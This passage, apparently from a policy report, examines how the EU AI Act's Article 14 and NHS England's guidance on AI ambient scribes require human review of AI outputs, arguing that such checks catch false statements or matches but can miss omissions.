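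Article 14 comes closest to a verification condition in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This check covers only the matches the system produces, so it could reveal a false match but not a person the system failed to identify.

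None of these requirements applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

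Awareness is also a weak requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that it will be difficult to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In psychological research, telling students to be unbiased was also less effective than giving them a specific question to answer. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 14, which could add detail. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk, according to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*.

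#### Official guidance on AI-written clinical notes

NHS England comes closer to recognising the problem. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, updated in March 2026, lists missing critical information among the clinical hazards of AI scribes and names automation bias as a risk. It advises hospitals and other providers to ask suppliers for evidence on rates of errors and omissions, and to audit notes regularly. But clinicians only have to "review and approve" the outputs before using them. A clinician could reasonably claim to have done this after checking every statement in a note without looking for omissions.

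In July 2026, NHS England and the UK's medical device regulator wrote to health service leaders about these products. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), makes users responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" AI-generated information before anyone relies on it for patient care. It also confirms that some scribes that only transcribe and summarise for a clinician to review do not count as medical devices, which makes the clinician's review an even more important safeguard. The letter tells organisations to teach staff that outputs may contain inaccuracies, but doesn't mention omissions.

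NHS England's separate guidance on patient data, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, requires clinicians to check the notes every time, soon enough for a "meaningful review". It also allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate. Deleting them protects privacy but removes the only complete source for tracing what was said.

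The guidance makes an exception for recordings that an organisation needs to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A hospital could use this to keep a random sample of recordings until someone has checked whether the important facts in them appear in the approved notes, and then delete the recordings. It would have to choose the sample before sign-off and tell patients that some recordings are kept longer.
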